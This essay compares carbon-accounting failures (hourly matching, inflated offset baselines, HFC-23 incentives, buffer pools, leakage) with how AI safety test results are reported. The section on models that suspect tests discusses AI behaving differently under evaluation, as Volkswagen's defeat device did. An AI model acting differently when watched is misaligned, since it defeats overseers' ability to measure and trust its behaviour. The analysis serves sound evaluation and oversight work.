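The "Three Pillars" theory is that certificates should match consumption in time and place and come from added capacity. Companies would then have to pay for clean power where and when the grid is short of it. Google is the best-known supporter of hourly matching among the technology companies. NewClimate Institute (2024), a research group that also favours it, lists Google with Vodafone, AstraZeneca and Iron Mountain among the backers of a coalition for round-the-clock clean power. The institute's 2025 monitor of the sector describes Microsoft as moving towards hourly matching too, though a company can buy power that way without wanting a compulsory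 rule. *Comments on the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision*, from two institutes at a Swiss university, concludes that the benefits of hourly matching outweigh the added complexity, particularly on grids that already have a lot of wind and solar.

The "Market Expansion" theory is that easy rules bring in more buyers and therefore more money. Companies would match their electricity use by the year and buy from almost anywhere. Amazon and Meta lead the Emissions First Partnership, which has pushed for looser rules. Amazon, Apple and others also signed a letter, reported by ESG Today, asking for hourly matching and deliverability to be optional. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in *U.S. Chamber Comments on Proposed Revisions to Greenhouse Gas Protocol Scope 2* (2026) that the revision would turn a reporting tool into a way of steering investment. Some companies with green reputations also have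 doubts. Mel Shank of the clothing company Patagonia told Insurance Journal (2026) that the rule would have "a chilling effect on investment in renewable energy", and also worried about Patagonia's suppliers.

The backers of looser rules stand to benefit from them, but their case has merit. A retailer with hundreds of small shops can pool their demand and sign one contract large enough to finance a wind farm. If it needs a separate contract in each region, none may be large enough to satisfy a lender. The climate benefit of a wind farm also depends on where it is built. The new wind farm in the earlier example saved 80,000 tonnes, but it would save only 20,000 on a grid where the displaced power emits 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A company in the cleaner region that wants to do the most good should therefore build in the dirtier one, but the deliverability requirement would stop it from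 counting that power in its inventory. GHG Protocol accepts that matching purchases by the year can be effective, and cheaper, in some settings.

But this argument only justifies reporting what the wind farm achieved. Readers take a market-based figure of zero to mean that the company's own servers ran on the wind farm's power, which the argument doesn't support.

In July the board chose to keep both theories and give each its own number. GHG Protocol's summary describes this as setting a direction. The minutes are more cautious. They record an informal poll in which a supermajority supported, in principle, developing two market-based metrics with different requirements and permitted claims. The working group must now work out the details.

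The owner of the data centre could then report that clean power covered 33 percent of its electricity at the time of use, under the strict metric, or that it bought clean power equal to 100 percent of its annual use, under the loose one. Both statements are true, and a reader would benefit from having both. The board left open whether companies must report both figures, only the strict one, or neither. If both are optional, most companies in the data centre's position will presumably publish the 100 percent figure.

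### The date has moved to 2028

GHG Protocol no longer expects to publish the final standard in late 2027, the date it gave before the consultation. Its answers about its 29 July announcements (GHG Protocol, 2026) put the second consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026), a news report from 29 July, still gave 2026 for the consultation and 2027 for the final standard, but the organisation's own timetable is the better guide. The delay comes partly from merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. Companies will also get time to adapt after publication, so the 2015 rules could govern most reports until about the end of the decade.

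Amazon announced a new carbon-intensity goal on 18 November. Carbon intensity means emissions per unit of something, so it can fall while total emissions rise. *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026) links the goal to the rising power demand of Amazon's data centres. A day after the announcement, in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026), Google described how it is expanding its use of certificates stamped with the hour of generation. The two companies have roughly kept the positions they took in 2024.

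SBTi moved faster than GHG Protocol and adopted a compromise that AI regulators could borrow. Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, which it explained in June in *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026), leaves hourly-matched targets optional. But large electricity users must measure and report their clean power by hourly accounting rules, according to SBTi's introduction to the standard. *Structural shifts and new opportunities for action under SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard*, a guide from 3Degrees, which sells climate services, puts the threshold at 10,000 megawatt-hours a year in any one region. The data centre in the example uses 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, so its owner would have to disclose the 33 percent.

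Companies can also seek recognition for doing better. The minimum for this is 50 percent hourly matching until 2030, 75 percent until 2035 and 90 percent after that (NewClimate Institute, 2026). The data centre would need another 40 megawatt-hours of night-time power a day to reach 50 percent, or another 136 to reach 90 percent. NewClimate considers the lack of a compulsory target a missed opportunity. Disclosure alone may still have some effect. Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, expects that some large businesses in Britain may have to review the tariffs that suppliers sell them as "100% renewable".

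### Which model did the test cover?

For an AI test result, the model version corresponds to the hour, and the setting in which people use the model, including its safeguards, tools and instructions, corresponds to the place. A developer who reports one test result for a whole product line is doing something close to annual matching.

A test result may not apply to the product a customer uses because of when the test was done. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models can be entirely right, but a customer in December, two releases later, would still have no outside opinion on the model they are using. Outside testers with pre-release access have the opposite problem, because they often examine a version that the developer may still change. A system card should therefore state whether each result comes from the final model and, if not, what changed.

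The setting can matter as much as the version. A test of how well Claude Fable's extra safeguards block dangerous biology questions is not evidence about Mythos, even though both use the same underlying model. Instructions matter too, as the drop in cheating in Kouremetis's tests showed. A model that can only answer questions has far fewer ways to do damage than the same model with a web browser, company passwords and permission to run code overnight.

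A developer could report the mismatch as a number. Suppose people send an assistant 240 million requests a day. The developer tested the version without tools, which handles 80 million of them, and the other 160 million go to a later version or to one that can run code. The test therefore covers 33 percent of requests. To calculate this, the developer needs only a log of which configuration answered each request.

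AI requests differ in risk far more than unmatched megawatt-hours at night do, so it matters which requests a coverage figure leaves out. A developer's own staff may use a new model for months before its release, with fewer safeguards and with the model able to access the code that trains its successor. If staff send one request in ten thousand, the developer could truthfully report 99.99 percent coverage while leaving out the setting where a misaligned model could do the most harm. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for internal use and for any other setting where the model has unusual access.

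### A model that suspects a test

Even a test of the right version in a realistic setting can mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) gives evidence that the conditions for this exist. In 96 percent of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model acts against the intentions of the people it works for.

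That number shows how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than believing it, and it doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. If the model also suspected a test in 96 percent of real tasks, the tests would represent real use quite well in this respect. They become unrepresentative when the two rates differ and the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, so testers need to measure both the difference in rates and the change in behaviour.

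Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs. If we take the runs at face value and treat them as independent, they rule out a true misbehaviour rate above about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and that suspicion might have changed its behaviour, only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing. A clean record over 40 runs is compatible with a rate as high as 7 percent. Even those 40 may be weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

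Power plants, by contrast, don't react to being measured. A wind turbine won't produce more, or a coal plant emit less, just because an auditor will read the meter. People can tamper with meters or choose which certificates to buy, but an accountant who randomly samples a hundred accurately metered hours can reliably infer something about the rest of the year.

Diesel cars are a closer comparison. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board, and the European Union later added road tests to its laboratory tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately,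 whereas an AI model may come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The AI case is therefore less blameworthy but harder to detect, since there may be no line of code for an investigator to find.

The equivalent of a road test is to monitor the model in real use. A developer can check a random sample of real sessions, with protections for users' privacy, and compare the rate of bad behaviour with the rate in tests. It can also build tests from copies of real tasks, so that the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Monitoring finds a harm only after the model has had the chance to cause it, so the most dangerous abilities have to be tested before release, despite the uncertainty about whether the results will hold in real use.

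### When a result should expire

An energy certificate carries its own date, so nobody can use wind power from 2015 to cover consumption in 2026. AI test results usually carry a date as well, but few people treat them as running out. They should have both an expiry date, after which nobody may rely on them, and validity conditions, which are the circumstances in which the result holds. A result should lapse early if:

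- the developer retrains the model or changes its standing instructions;
- the model gains a tool, a permission or a group of users that the test didn't include;
- the developer loosens a safeguard, or outsiders publish a way around it;
- monitoring shows that the model behaves differently in use, or suspects tests far more often than it suspects ordinary tasks.

The expiry date is a backstop for changes that nobody notices, so the validity period has to be short. Claude 5.2 came ten weeks after 5.1, and at that pace a certificate valid for a year would outlast about five releases.

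Developers will object to the cost, as opponents of hourly matching did, and they have a point. Some updates only fix a typing error, and running every test again after each one would waste the time of evaluators, who are scarce. Evaluators could limit the burden by adapting the GHG Protocol's exemptions. They could repeat a short set of tests after every update and run the full set only for large changes and for settings where a failure would be serious. Size should matter less than it does in electricity, because a small internal deployment can be the riskiest one.

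The legacy clause is a worse precedent for AI, because a test the developer paid for last spring doesn't keep a model safe. The clause protects a company that signed a fifteen-year contract in good faith under the old rules, and the wind farm keeps producing power whichever rules apply.

Expiry also needs a consequence. A buyer could treat an expired result as missing and assume the rate of the worst comparable model. That would give the developer a reason to repeat the test before the old result expires. Someone other than the developer should set the expiry date.

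## Compared with what: baselines and additionality

A developer can test the right model in the right setting and still claim too much for the result. Credit for an improvement depends on the baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the work. No one can measure a baseline directly, and most of the offset scandals resulted from baselines that were too high.

### How a forest earns 600,000 credits

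Verra, the programme that approves most voluntary credits, gives an example of the calculation in its technical review of its critics. If a forest would have released 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide without a project and releases 10 with it, the project has saved 40 tonnes. Satellites can check the 10 tonnes, but nobody can check the 50 because the scenario without the project never happened.

Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares of forest. Its developer predicts that 2 percent, or 2,000 hectares, would disappear each year without protection. Satellites show a loss of 0.5 percent, or 500 hectares. The developer therefore claims that the project saved 1,500 hectares. If clearing one hectare releases 400 tonnes, the project earns 600,000 credits a year.

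Suppose comparable land without a project lost 0.6 percent. The project then saved only 100 hectares, so only 40,000 of its credits represent avoided emissions. It received the other 560,000 because the forecast overstated the loss.

A developer who raised the forecast to 3 percent would gain another 400,000 credits without doing any more conservation work. Few people in the market have a reason to object. Many buyers want cheap credits, and Verra collected ten cents from developers for every credit it verified, according to SourceMaterial's *The Carbon Con* (2023).

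A credit can fail in two ways here, and the formula used by Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, keeps them apart:

share of credits that are real = additionality × (baseline − project emissions − leakage) ÷ credits issued

Additionality is 1 if the project needed the credit money to go ahead and 0 if it would have happened anyway. The baseline here is the best later estimate, not the developer's forecast. In the example, the comparable land implies a baseline of 240,000 tonnes, and the project emitted 200,000. With full additionality and no leakage, the answer is 40,000 ÷ 600,000, or 6.7 percent. A wind farm that its owner would have built anyway scores zero, however accurately anyone measures its output.

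### What happened on comparable land

Economists can't observe how much forest a project's land would have lost without the project, but they can estimate it from similar land. In 2020, West, Börner and colleagues did this for 12 projects in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*. (REDD+ is the usual name for schemes that earn credits by preventing deforestation.) For each project, they took a handful of unprotected rural properties and weighted them so that the blend had lost forest at the same pace as the project's land before the project began. They then compared later forest loss on the project's land with loss in this blend, called a synthetic control. They also ran the calculation on land where no project had started, to see how big a gap could arise by chance.

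Deforestation was consistently lower than in the control at only four of the 12 projects, and only one of those differences was larger than chance would explain. Brazil's own policy accounts for much of this. The government had cut deforestation sharply between 2004 and 2012, but most projects had based their forecasts on earlier years, when deforestation was higher, so they were claiming credit for a fall that happened across the whole region. The one developer whose baseline was lower than the control had used a model built with local people instead of extending the historical trend.

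*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), by the same lead author, extended the method to six other countries and found evidence of reduced deforestation at six of 26 project sites. Eighteen of the projects had published enough data to count their credits. The developers of those 18 had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020, and the team estimated that 5.5 million of them, about 6 percent, would represent real cuts in emissions.

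A January 2023 investigation by the Guardian, Die Zeit and SourceMaterial turned this research into front-page news. SourceMaterial reported that 94 percent of about 95 million credits from 29 projects were likely to be worthless, and that only eight of the projects reduced emissions at all. Carbon Brief's *more than 90% of rainforest carbon offsets by biggest provider are worthless* quotes the Guardian's story as calling the credits "largely worthless".

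The reporters also showed how developers arrived at such numbers. South Pole, the developer of the Kariba project in Zimbabwe, first estimated that the project would prevent 52 million tonnes of emissions and later raised this to 197 million. South Pole said that it had started with a more cautious version of the model and that Verra had objected. Verra declined to comment on whether it had asked for a recalculation. In another case, a reviewer warned Verra that a proposed method would "grossly overestimate deforestation" and suggested a correction. Verra's final version let each project use either the corrected method or the original.

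### Verra's reply, and two tests of it

Verra rejected the findings, arguing in its short response that synthetic controls miss the local causes of deforestation and that projects are deliberately located where the threat is acute. In its longer review, it added that the two West studies omitted farming practices and access to markets, used too few comparison areas and relied on coarse satellite data. Verra also objected that the journalists hadn't published their analysis.

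Some of this is fair. The 94 percent figure in the 2023 study is a share of the credits that developers forecast, but Verra issues credits only after monitoring. By November 2021 the 18 projects had issued 62 million credits, not 89 million, so the share of issued credits backed by real reductions would be nearer 9 percent than 6. The wording also softened. The January preprint stated that most projects "have not reduced deforestation", while *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (2023), the version published in Science that August, stated that most had not *significantly* reduced it. The difference matters because a small sample can easily miss a small real effect.

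Verra preferred *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, a 2022 study by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and others. It compared small patches of forest inside 40 projects with matched patches outside and found 47 percent less deforestation inside. This result and the earlier one can both be true. If the forest in the example had halved its loss, from 0.6 percent to 0.3, it would have saved 300 hectares and earned 120,000 real credits. But it would have received 680,000 credits, because they were calculated against the forecast of 2 percent.

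Two papers from this spring properly tested the industry's objections. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. It found that 36 of them had slowed deforestation, though only 12 by a statistically significant amount. Together, the 44 projects had still claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, that ratio drops to about 4.

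The global maps that academics use detected slightly more forest loss inside the projects than the developers' own maps did, so the satellite data was not at fault. The reference areas that developers had picked to represent their forests were a much bigger problem. One Peruvian project's reference area was on average 13.8 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, the study's stand-in for accessibility, while the project was 25.5 hours away. Loggers and farmers reach the nearer land first. Forecasting added to the problem, and in some cases another approved method would have given the same project a credible number.

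In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) addressed Verra's point about local causes by estimating how strong a hidden local factor would have to be to make the developers' claims correct. The 23 projects had together claimed 3.9 times too much, though five had claimed less than they achieved. A hidden factor as influential as accessibility, the strongest factor the researchers could measure, would justify the claims of five more. One twice as strong would bring the number of justified claims to 15, and one three times as strong to 17.

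So Verra could be right about particular projects, and one study is not enough to show that any single project is worthless. Probst and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.4 between the two research groups' estimates for the 26 projects both had examined. But the evidence for large over-crediting across the group is strong. Nobody has identified a hidden factor twice as powerful as accessibility, and even that would leave eight of the 23 claims too high.

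### Beyond forests

Over-crediting does not appear to be limited to forest projects. Probst and colleagues collected 14 studies of 2,346 projects of several kinds, which had earned 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimated that 812 million of these, roughly five in six, represented no real reduction in emissions.

| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
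|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | Farms with credit money were no less viable than farms without it |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% | Owners who already logged little joined and were compared with the average |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overstated use of the stoves and the fuel they saved |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Plants produced more of the gas |
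| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Forecasts exaggerated forest loss |
| Destroying HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% | Plants produced more of the gas, but less extremely |

The researchers entered zero wherever studies found no statistically significant effect, which is a little harsh. But the totals don't account for fires that later destroy credited forests, or for two projects claiming the same tonne.

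American forest management is the most instructive row because credits could be overissued without anyone exaggerating. The rules compared each forest with the regional average for its type. Owners whose land had been logged lightly for decades were already above that average when they joined, so they could collect credits without changing anything. Economists call this adverse selection. The regional average may have been accurate, but it didn't represent the owners who signed up.

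Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, reviewed the literature and found that the most popular programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. Their review suggests that tighter checking may not be enough. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism had more oversight than any other scheme of its time, yet an analysis for the European Commission found that 85 percent of the projects it covered were unlikely to deliver what they promised. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions almost perfectly and still not know whether its owners would have bought the new equipment without the credits. Only the owners know that, and they get paid only if they say they would not have.

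### Paying plants to destroy a gas they make

The most notorious case involves HFC-23, a waste gas from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kyoto Protocol treated a tonne of HFC-23 as warming the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned a tonne of it could earn 11,700 credits. The German research institute Öko-Institut warned early on that the credits could be worth more than it cost to make the refrigerant, so factories might expand, or new ones open, just to produce the waste gas.

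Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year. If waste gas amounts to 2 percent of output, the plant destroys 200 tonnes of it. If the operator runs the process carelessly and the waste rises to 3 percent, the plant destroys 300 tonnes and earns another 1.17 million credits. An auditor would find that the plant had destroyed all 300 tonnes.

The rules limited how much gas a plant could claim for, and plants adjusted their production to earn credits. The environmental campaign group EIA (2010) pointed out that several plants produced exactly as much refrigerant each year as was eligible for credits. Two plants produced waste gas at a lower rate when they couldn't claim credits than when they could. Lambert Schneider's 2011 study of 19 projects documented the pattern, and a published comment on it, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, called the evidence compelling. The problem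 was worse in Russia, where plants' waste gas jumped as soon as more waste meant more credits, reaching up to 85 times the standard international estimate at the plants making SF6.

HFC-23 projects nevertheless have the best score in the table. Without credits or regulation, a factory has no reason to burn the gas, so these projects were almost certainly additional. The problem was the baseline, which the seller controlled and could raise by polluting more. The UN programme's board revised the method, but by then demand for the credits had disappeared, and most plants never used the new version.

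AI developers could run into the same problem without intending to mislead anyone. If a company rewards its safety team for the number of dangerous flaws it fixes, the team can earn a larger reward when the model starts out with more flaws. A developer can also compare its finished product with a version trained to comply with every request, which many developers build for testing. Almost any safeguard looks impressive next to that version. The comparison shows the safeguards' combined effect, but a customer deciding whether to upgrade needs to know how the product compares with the previous release.

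### What reform has fixed

Defenders of offsets have a better case than the headlines suggest. Most forest projects did slow deforestation, and some claimed less than they achieved, including two in Madagascar and one in Peru in Swinfield and colleagues' analysis. Romm and colleagues identify landfill gas capture, certain cookstove schemes and some forms of carbon removal as free of the basic flaws of other project types. Among cookstove methods, metering the fuel people burn carries the lowest risk of over-crediting, because it replaces surveys in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants.

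Two scientists who wrote a commentary on the 2023 study saw worthless credits as a threat to forest conservation funding, according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023). The voluntary market lost more than $1.1 billion in value that year. A project that overstated its carbon cuts by a factor of fifteen may still have been paying the only rangers in its district.

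That is a reason to fund the rangers, but it doesn't make the figure of 600,000 credits accurate. If the project in the example can sell only 40,000, each has to cost fifteen times as much to raise the same sum. Airlines and software companies may not want to pay that. If they don't, the low price depended on the inflated baseline. Romm and colleagues suggest that buyers present payments for conservation as contributions and stop subtracting them from their own emissions.

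Verra now reassesses baselines every six years instead of every ten in most countries. On 27 November 2023, Third World Network reported, it published a new forest method under which Verra itself manages baseline setting. Swinfield and colleagues consider the method a real improvement, since developers no longer pick their own reference areas and data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits do the analysis.

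Swinfield and colleagues also point out that the new method still forecasts forest loss from a whole region's average over the past five or six years. In regions without projects, actual losses have differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 percent. Random errors would roughly cancel out, but these won't if regions tend to join when they expect deforestation to fall, which is the American forest owners' adverse selection on a larger scale. The researchers therefore want programmes to issue credits only after comparing the project with similar land over the same years. Sellers would then not know in advance how many credits a given amount of protection would earn, which is probably the main reason few programmes do this for existing forests.

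The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market now puts a quality label on credits that meet its principles. In August 2024 it refused the label to the existing methods for renewable energy projects because their tests of additionality were too weak. Those methods then accounted for about 236 million unused credits, roughly a third of the market. That November it approved Verra's new forest method. A buyer can now avoid the worst categories without reading the economic research. However, the Council assesses programmes and methods, not the baseline of each project, so a labelled forest credit still depends on the kind of forecast that worries Swinfield and colleagues. Credits without the label also remain on sale. Verra and Gold Standard stopped accepting new wind and solar projects in most countries in 2019, but other certifiers took them on. Romm and colleagues cite a 2024 report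 that buyers' use of renewable energy credits had risen since then.

### A safety score that rises from 95 to 99 percent

AI companies seldom use the word "baseline", but many of their claims rely on one. Suppose a developer adds a new safety measure, and the share of dangerous requests that its model handles correctly rises from 95 percent to 99 percent. But the new model is also more capable, and without the measure it would have scored 98.5 percent.

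| Per million dangerous requests | Failures |
|---|---|
| Old model | 50,000 |
| New model without the safety measure | 15,000 |
| New model with the safety measure | 10,000 |

The developer can truthfully announce that failures fell by 40,000, but the measure prevented only 5,000 of them. If the developer credits the measure with the whole drop, it overstates the effect eightfold, about midway between the two ratios Swinfield and colleagues found for forests.

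The measure may still be worth having, since it removed a third of the failures that would otherwise have remained. Small differences are also hard to establish. On a test of 1,000 requests, the new model would fail about 15 times without the measure and 10 times with it, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. With a separate set of requests for each version, the developer would need nearly 8,000 per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

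In 2024, Ren and colleagues gave the first broad answer to how often capability alone raises a safety score. They took the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models, and used it as a general capability score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed.

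On many safety benchmarks, scores closely tracked general capability. More capable models scored higher on tests of truthfulness, ethical knowledge and human preference, so a developer could have shown "safety progress" on those tests just by training a bigger model. Other benchmarks measured something separate from capability, including some tests of social bias and of resistance to deliberate attacks. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe. The scoring formula could matter as much as the subject of the test. One common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy also rewards accuracy, and its scores followed capability closely, while scores on another measure that isolates the mismatch hardly did.

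Those correlations come from models of 2024 and earlier, and nobody should apply them to today's models without measuring again. The method remains more useful than the numbers, but people who cite the paper to criticize a benchmark tend to forget the method's limit. If a model gives fewer false answers because it knows more, its users are still better off. A high correlation means that one can't tell from the score whether the safety work achieved anything, which is a much narrower criticism than calling the benchmark useless.

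The comparison with carbon is also looser here. An offset credit's value depends entirely on the difference between the forest and its baseline, but a customer who wants to know whether a model is safe enough cares mostly about the 99 percent, whatever caused it. The baseline is essential when the developer claims that a particular measure works, that its safety spending is effective, or that a regulator can leave the problem to companies because they are already solving it.

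AI developers also have an advantage over forest economists, because they can often create the missing comparison. Nobody can rerun the years from 2010 to 2020 without the forest project, but a developer can switch off a filter that screens a model's answers and repeat the test the same day. Measures built into training are harder to test this way, since a fair comparison may require training a second model, which is very expensive for the largest models. Developers can try the measure on a smaller model first and say that they did. They have little excuse for reporting only before-and-after results for safeguards they can switch off.

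### "No worse than existing models"

Developers sometimes defend a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk from what is already available. The argument has a sound basis, because if a criminal can get the same help from another model, refusing it in this one may prevent very little harm. An honest estimate of a release's effect has to account for that.

As a standard for acceptable risk, though, comparison with models already on sale lets the limit keep rising. Suppose each developer may release a model up to 10 percent riskier than the riskiest comparable one on sale, perhaps because testers can't reliably detect a smaller difference. After ten such releases, the permitted risk would be 2.6 times the original level, even though each developer could truthfully say it had changed almost nothing. That would take about two years at the pace of the latest Claude releases, which were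 ten weeks apart.

Some companies have written a version of this into their rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI had to first judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and had to acknowledge the change publicly. Those conditions make the clause much better than a bare promise to be no worse than others, but OpenAI still decides whether they have been met.

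The forest reformers want a baseline that moves. They would compare a project with similar land in the same years, so that a regional fall in deforestation no longer earns anybody credits. That works as long as the project has no influence over the other land, and West and colleagues warned that someone could deliberately degrade the control areas to make a project look better. AI developers produce both the new model and the models it is compared with, so each risky release makes the next one look more normal, much as refrigerant plants had more to destroy with each extra tonne of waste gas they produced.

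A fixed reference point would prevent this. To measure how much a model helps with weapons, testers can compare people who use it with similar people who have only textbooks and an ordinary search engine. To measure cheating or obedience, they can keep a named model from a given date and run it through every new test. A developer could still report how its model compares with current competitors, alongside the comparison with the fixed reference. In the example above, the tenth release would then be reported as 10 percent riskier than its rivals and 160 percent riskier than the model everyone started from.

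The AI developer should also have to name its comparison before it sees the results. Developers of forest offset projects could try several approved methods and keep the one that produced the most credits. A company with a dozen older models and twenty benchmarks has 240 comparisons to choose from, and at least one will probably make the new model look good.

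## Whether a promise lasts and whether the risk has moved elsewhere

Even a benefit that beats an honest baseline can disappear later. A forest project may really save 40,000 tonnes before the forest burns down, or the loggers it kept out may cut down a different forest. Carbon accountants call the later loss of a credited benefit a reversal. Leakage is their term for harm that moves outside the boundary they are measuring. AI safety promises can fail in both ways. A developer can rewrite its framework after earning trust for it, and a risk can move somewhere the framework doesn't cover.

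### How California insures its forests

California lets polluters cover part of their emissions with offset credits, and about 80 percent of those credits come from forests (Cullenward and Burtraw 2022, *Carbon Offsets*). State law requires the offsets to be permanent, and the regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), interprets this as 100 years. A forest could burn in that time, so each project contributes some of its credits to a buffer pool, a reserve of unsold credits. When a fire releases credited carbon, CARB cancels one credit from the pool for each tonne lost, and the credits already sold remain valid.

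Suppose a project earns 1,000,000 credits. Under the 2015 rules, it contributes 2 to 4 percent of them to the pool for fire risk, 3 percent for insects and disease, 3 percent for storms and floods, and 1 to 9 percent for bankruptcy and similar problems. If the total is 12 percent, the project contributes 120,000 credits and sells 880,000. If a fire later releases 300,000 tonnes, CARB cancels 300,000 credits from the pool, and other projects' contributions in effect cover 180,000 of them.

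Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, tested whether the pool was large enough. By January 2022, projects had contributed 31.0 million credits, about 6 million of which were set aside to cover fire losses over 100 years. The researchers compared maps of fires and projects and found that six projects had burned. CARB had already cancelled 1.1 million credits for two of them. For the other four, they used satellite-based maps of tree deaths to estimate losses of 4.6 to 5.7 million credits. Combined losses from about ten years of fires equaled an estimated 95 to 114 percent of the 100-year fire reserve.

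The study found no published analysis justifying the contribution rates. The same rates applied to forests in upstate New York and the dry West. A single tree disease could cause losses equal to 82 to 159 percent of the reserve for insects and disease, although that estimate is based on scenarios rather than actual losses.

The Climate Trust's *California ARB Buffer Mitigates Current Wildfire Risk to Forest Carbon Projects* defends the pool, even though the Trust's estimate of the losses in three of the burned projects, 6.8 million tonnes, was higher than the critics' 4.3 to 5.5 million. The two sides disagree mainly about what such losses mean. Any credit in the pool can cover any kind of loss, so credits meant for disease or bankruptcy can cover fire losses, as long as those other losses don't also occur.

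### The pool since 2022

According to CarbonPlan (2023), the research group where Badgley works, fires had consumed nearly a third of the pool by November 2023. Badgley (2025) estimated in *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* that the share had reached almost 40 percent by September 2025, twice the share meant to cover a century of fires.

Yet the official balance has hardly changed, from 28.3 million credits in September 2025 to 27.9 million on 2 July 2026, according to CARB's *Linked California and Québec Cap-and-Invest Programs Compliance Instrument Report* (2026). New projects keep adding credits, but each also adds a forest that can burn, so a steady balance is weak evidence that the pool can meet its obligations.

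The balance can also omit known losses. A fire in September 2020 apparently destroyed a project in Oregon, and the rules give owners 23 months to report a verified loss. Five years later, the public still had no figure, and Badgley calculated that including the loss would shrink the pool by roughly 10 percent. Fires caused more losses this summer. Badgley (2026), in *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*, expected the pool to lose over 500,000 credits from one burned project and at least as many from another.

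Wu, Badgley and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of the shortfall in *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks*. They mapped the risk of fire, drought and other natural losses across the United States under climate change and found the pool too small by an average factor of 6.3 (range 2.2 to 8.0). If that factor applies evenly, a project that now sets aside 8 to 10 percent of its credits for natural risks would need to set aside at least half.

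Regulators have begun to respond. A draft tool under the Paris Agreement would base the assumed risk on location, according to the Kleinman Center's *An Empirical Approach to Quantifying Forest Carbon Risks*, whose author worked on both the tool and the study. ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets, reports a simpler fix in California, where CARB will remove one emission permit from the next year's budget for each offset a polluter uses. A credit from a burned forest will no longer raise the total that California's polluters may emit. This is a better safeguard than the pool because it works even if every forecast of fire is wrong.

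### Timber from somewhere else

The United States sharply restricted logging on federal land in the Pacific Northwest around 1990, largely to protect the northern spotted owl. In 2004, the economists David Wear and Brian Murray estimated that other landowners in the American West had replaced 43 percent of the lost timber. The estimate rose to 58 percent when they counted the whole country and 84 percent when they included Canada.

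For every 100 trees that loggers spared on federal land, they cut about 84 others elsewhere. Inspecting only the protected forests would not have revealed this.

### Nine versions of one policy

Like the seller of a forest credit, an AI developer with a safety framework benefits from its promise before it has to keep it. Employees may join the developer, and legislators may hold off on regulating it, partly because it has promised to stop at a certain point. If it later withdraws the promise, it will already have had some of the benefit.

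Anthropic's policy is the easiest to follow because the company publishes a change log. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them this year. These are the main changes recorded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

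| Version | Loosened or removed | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold safety margin | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
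| 3.0, February 2026 | Strictest safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry | Regular risk reports, a public roadmap and some outside review |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | A trust that helps govern the company can demand outside review |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff must receive the unredacted risk report | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction |

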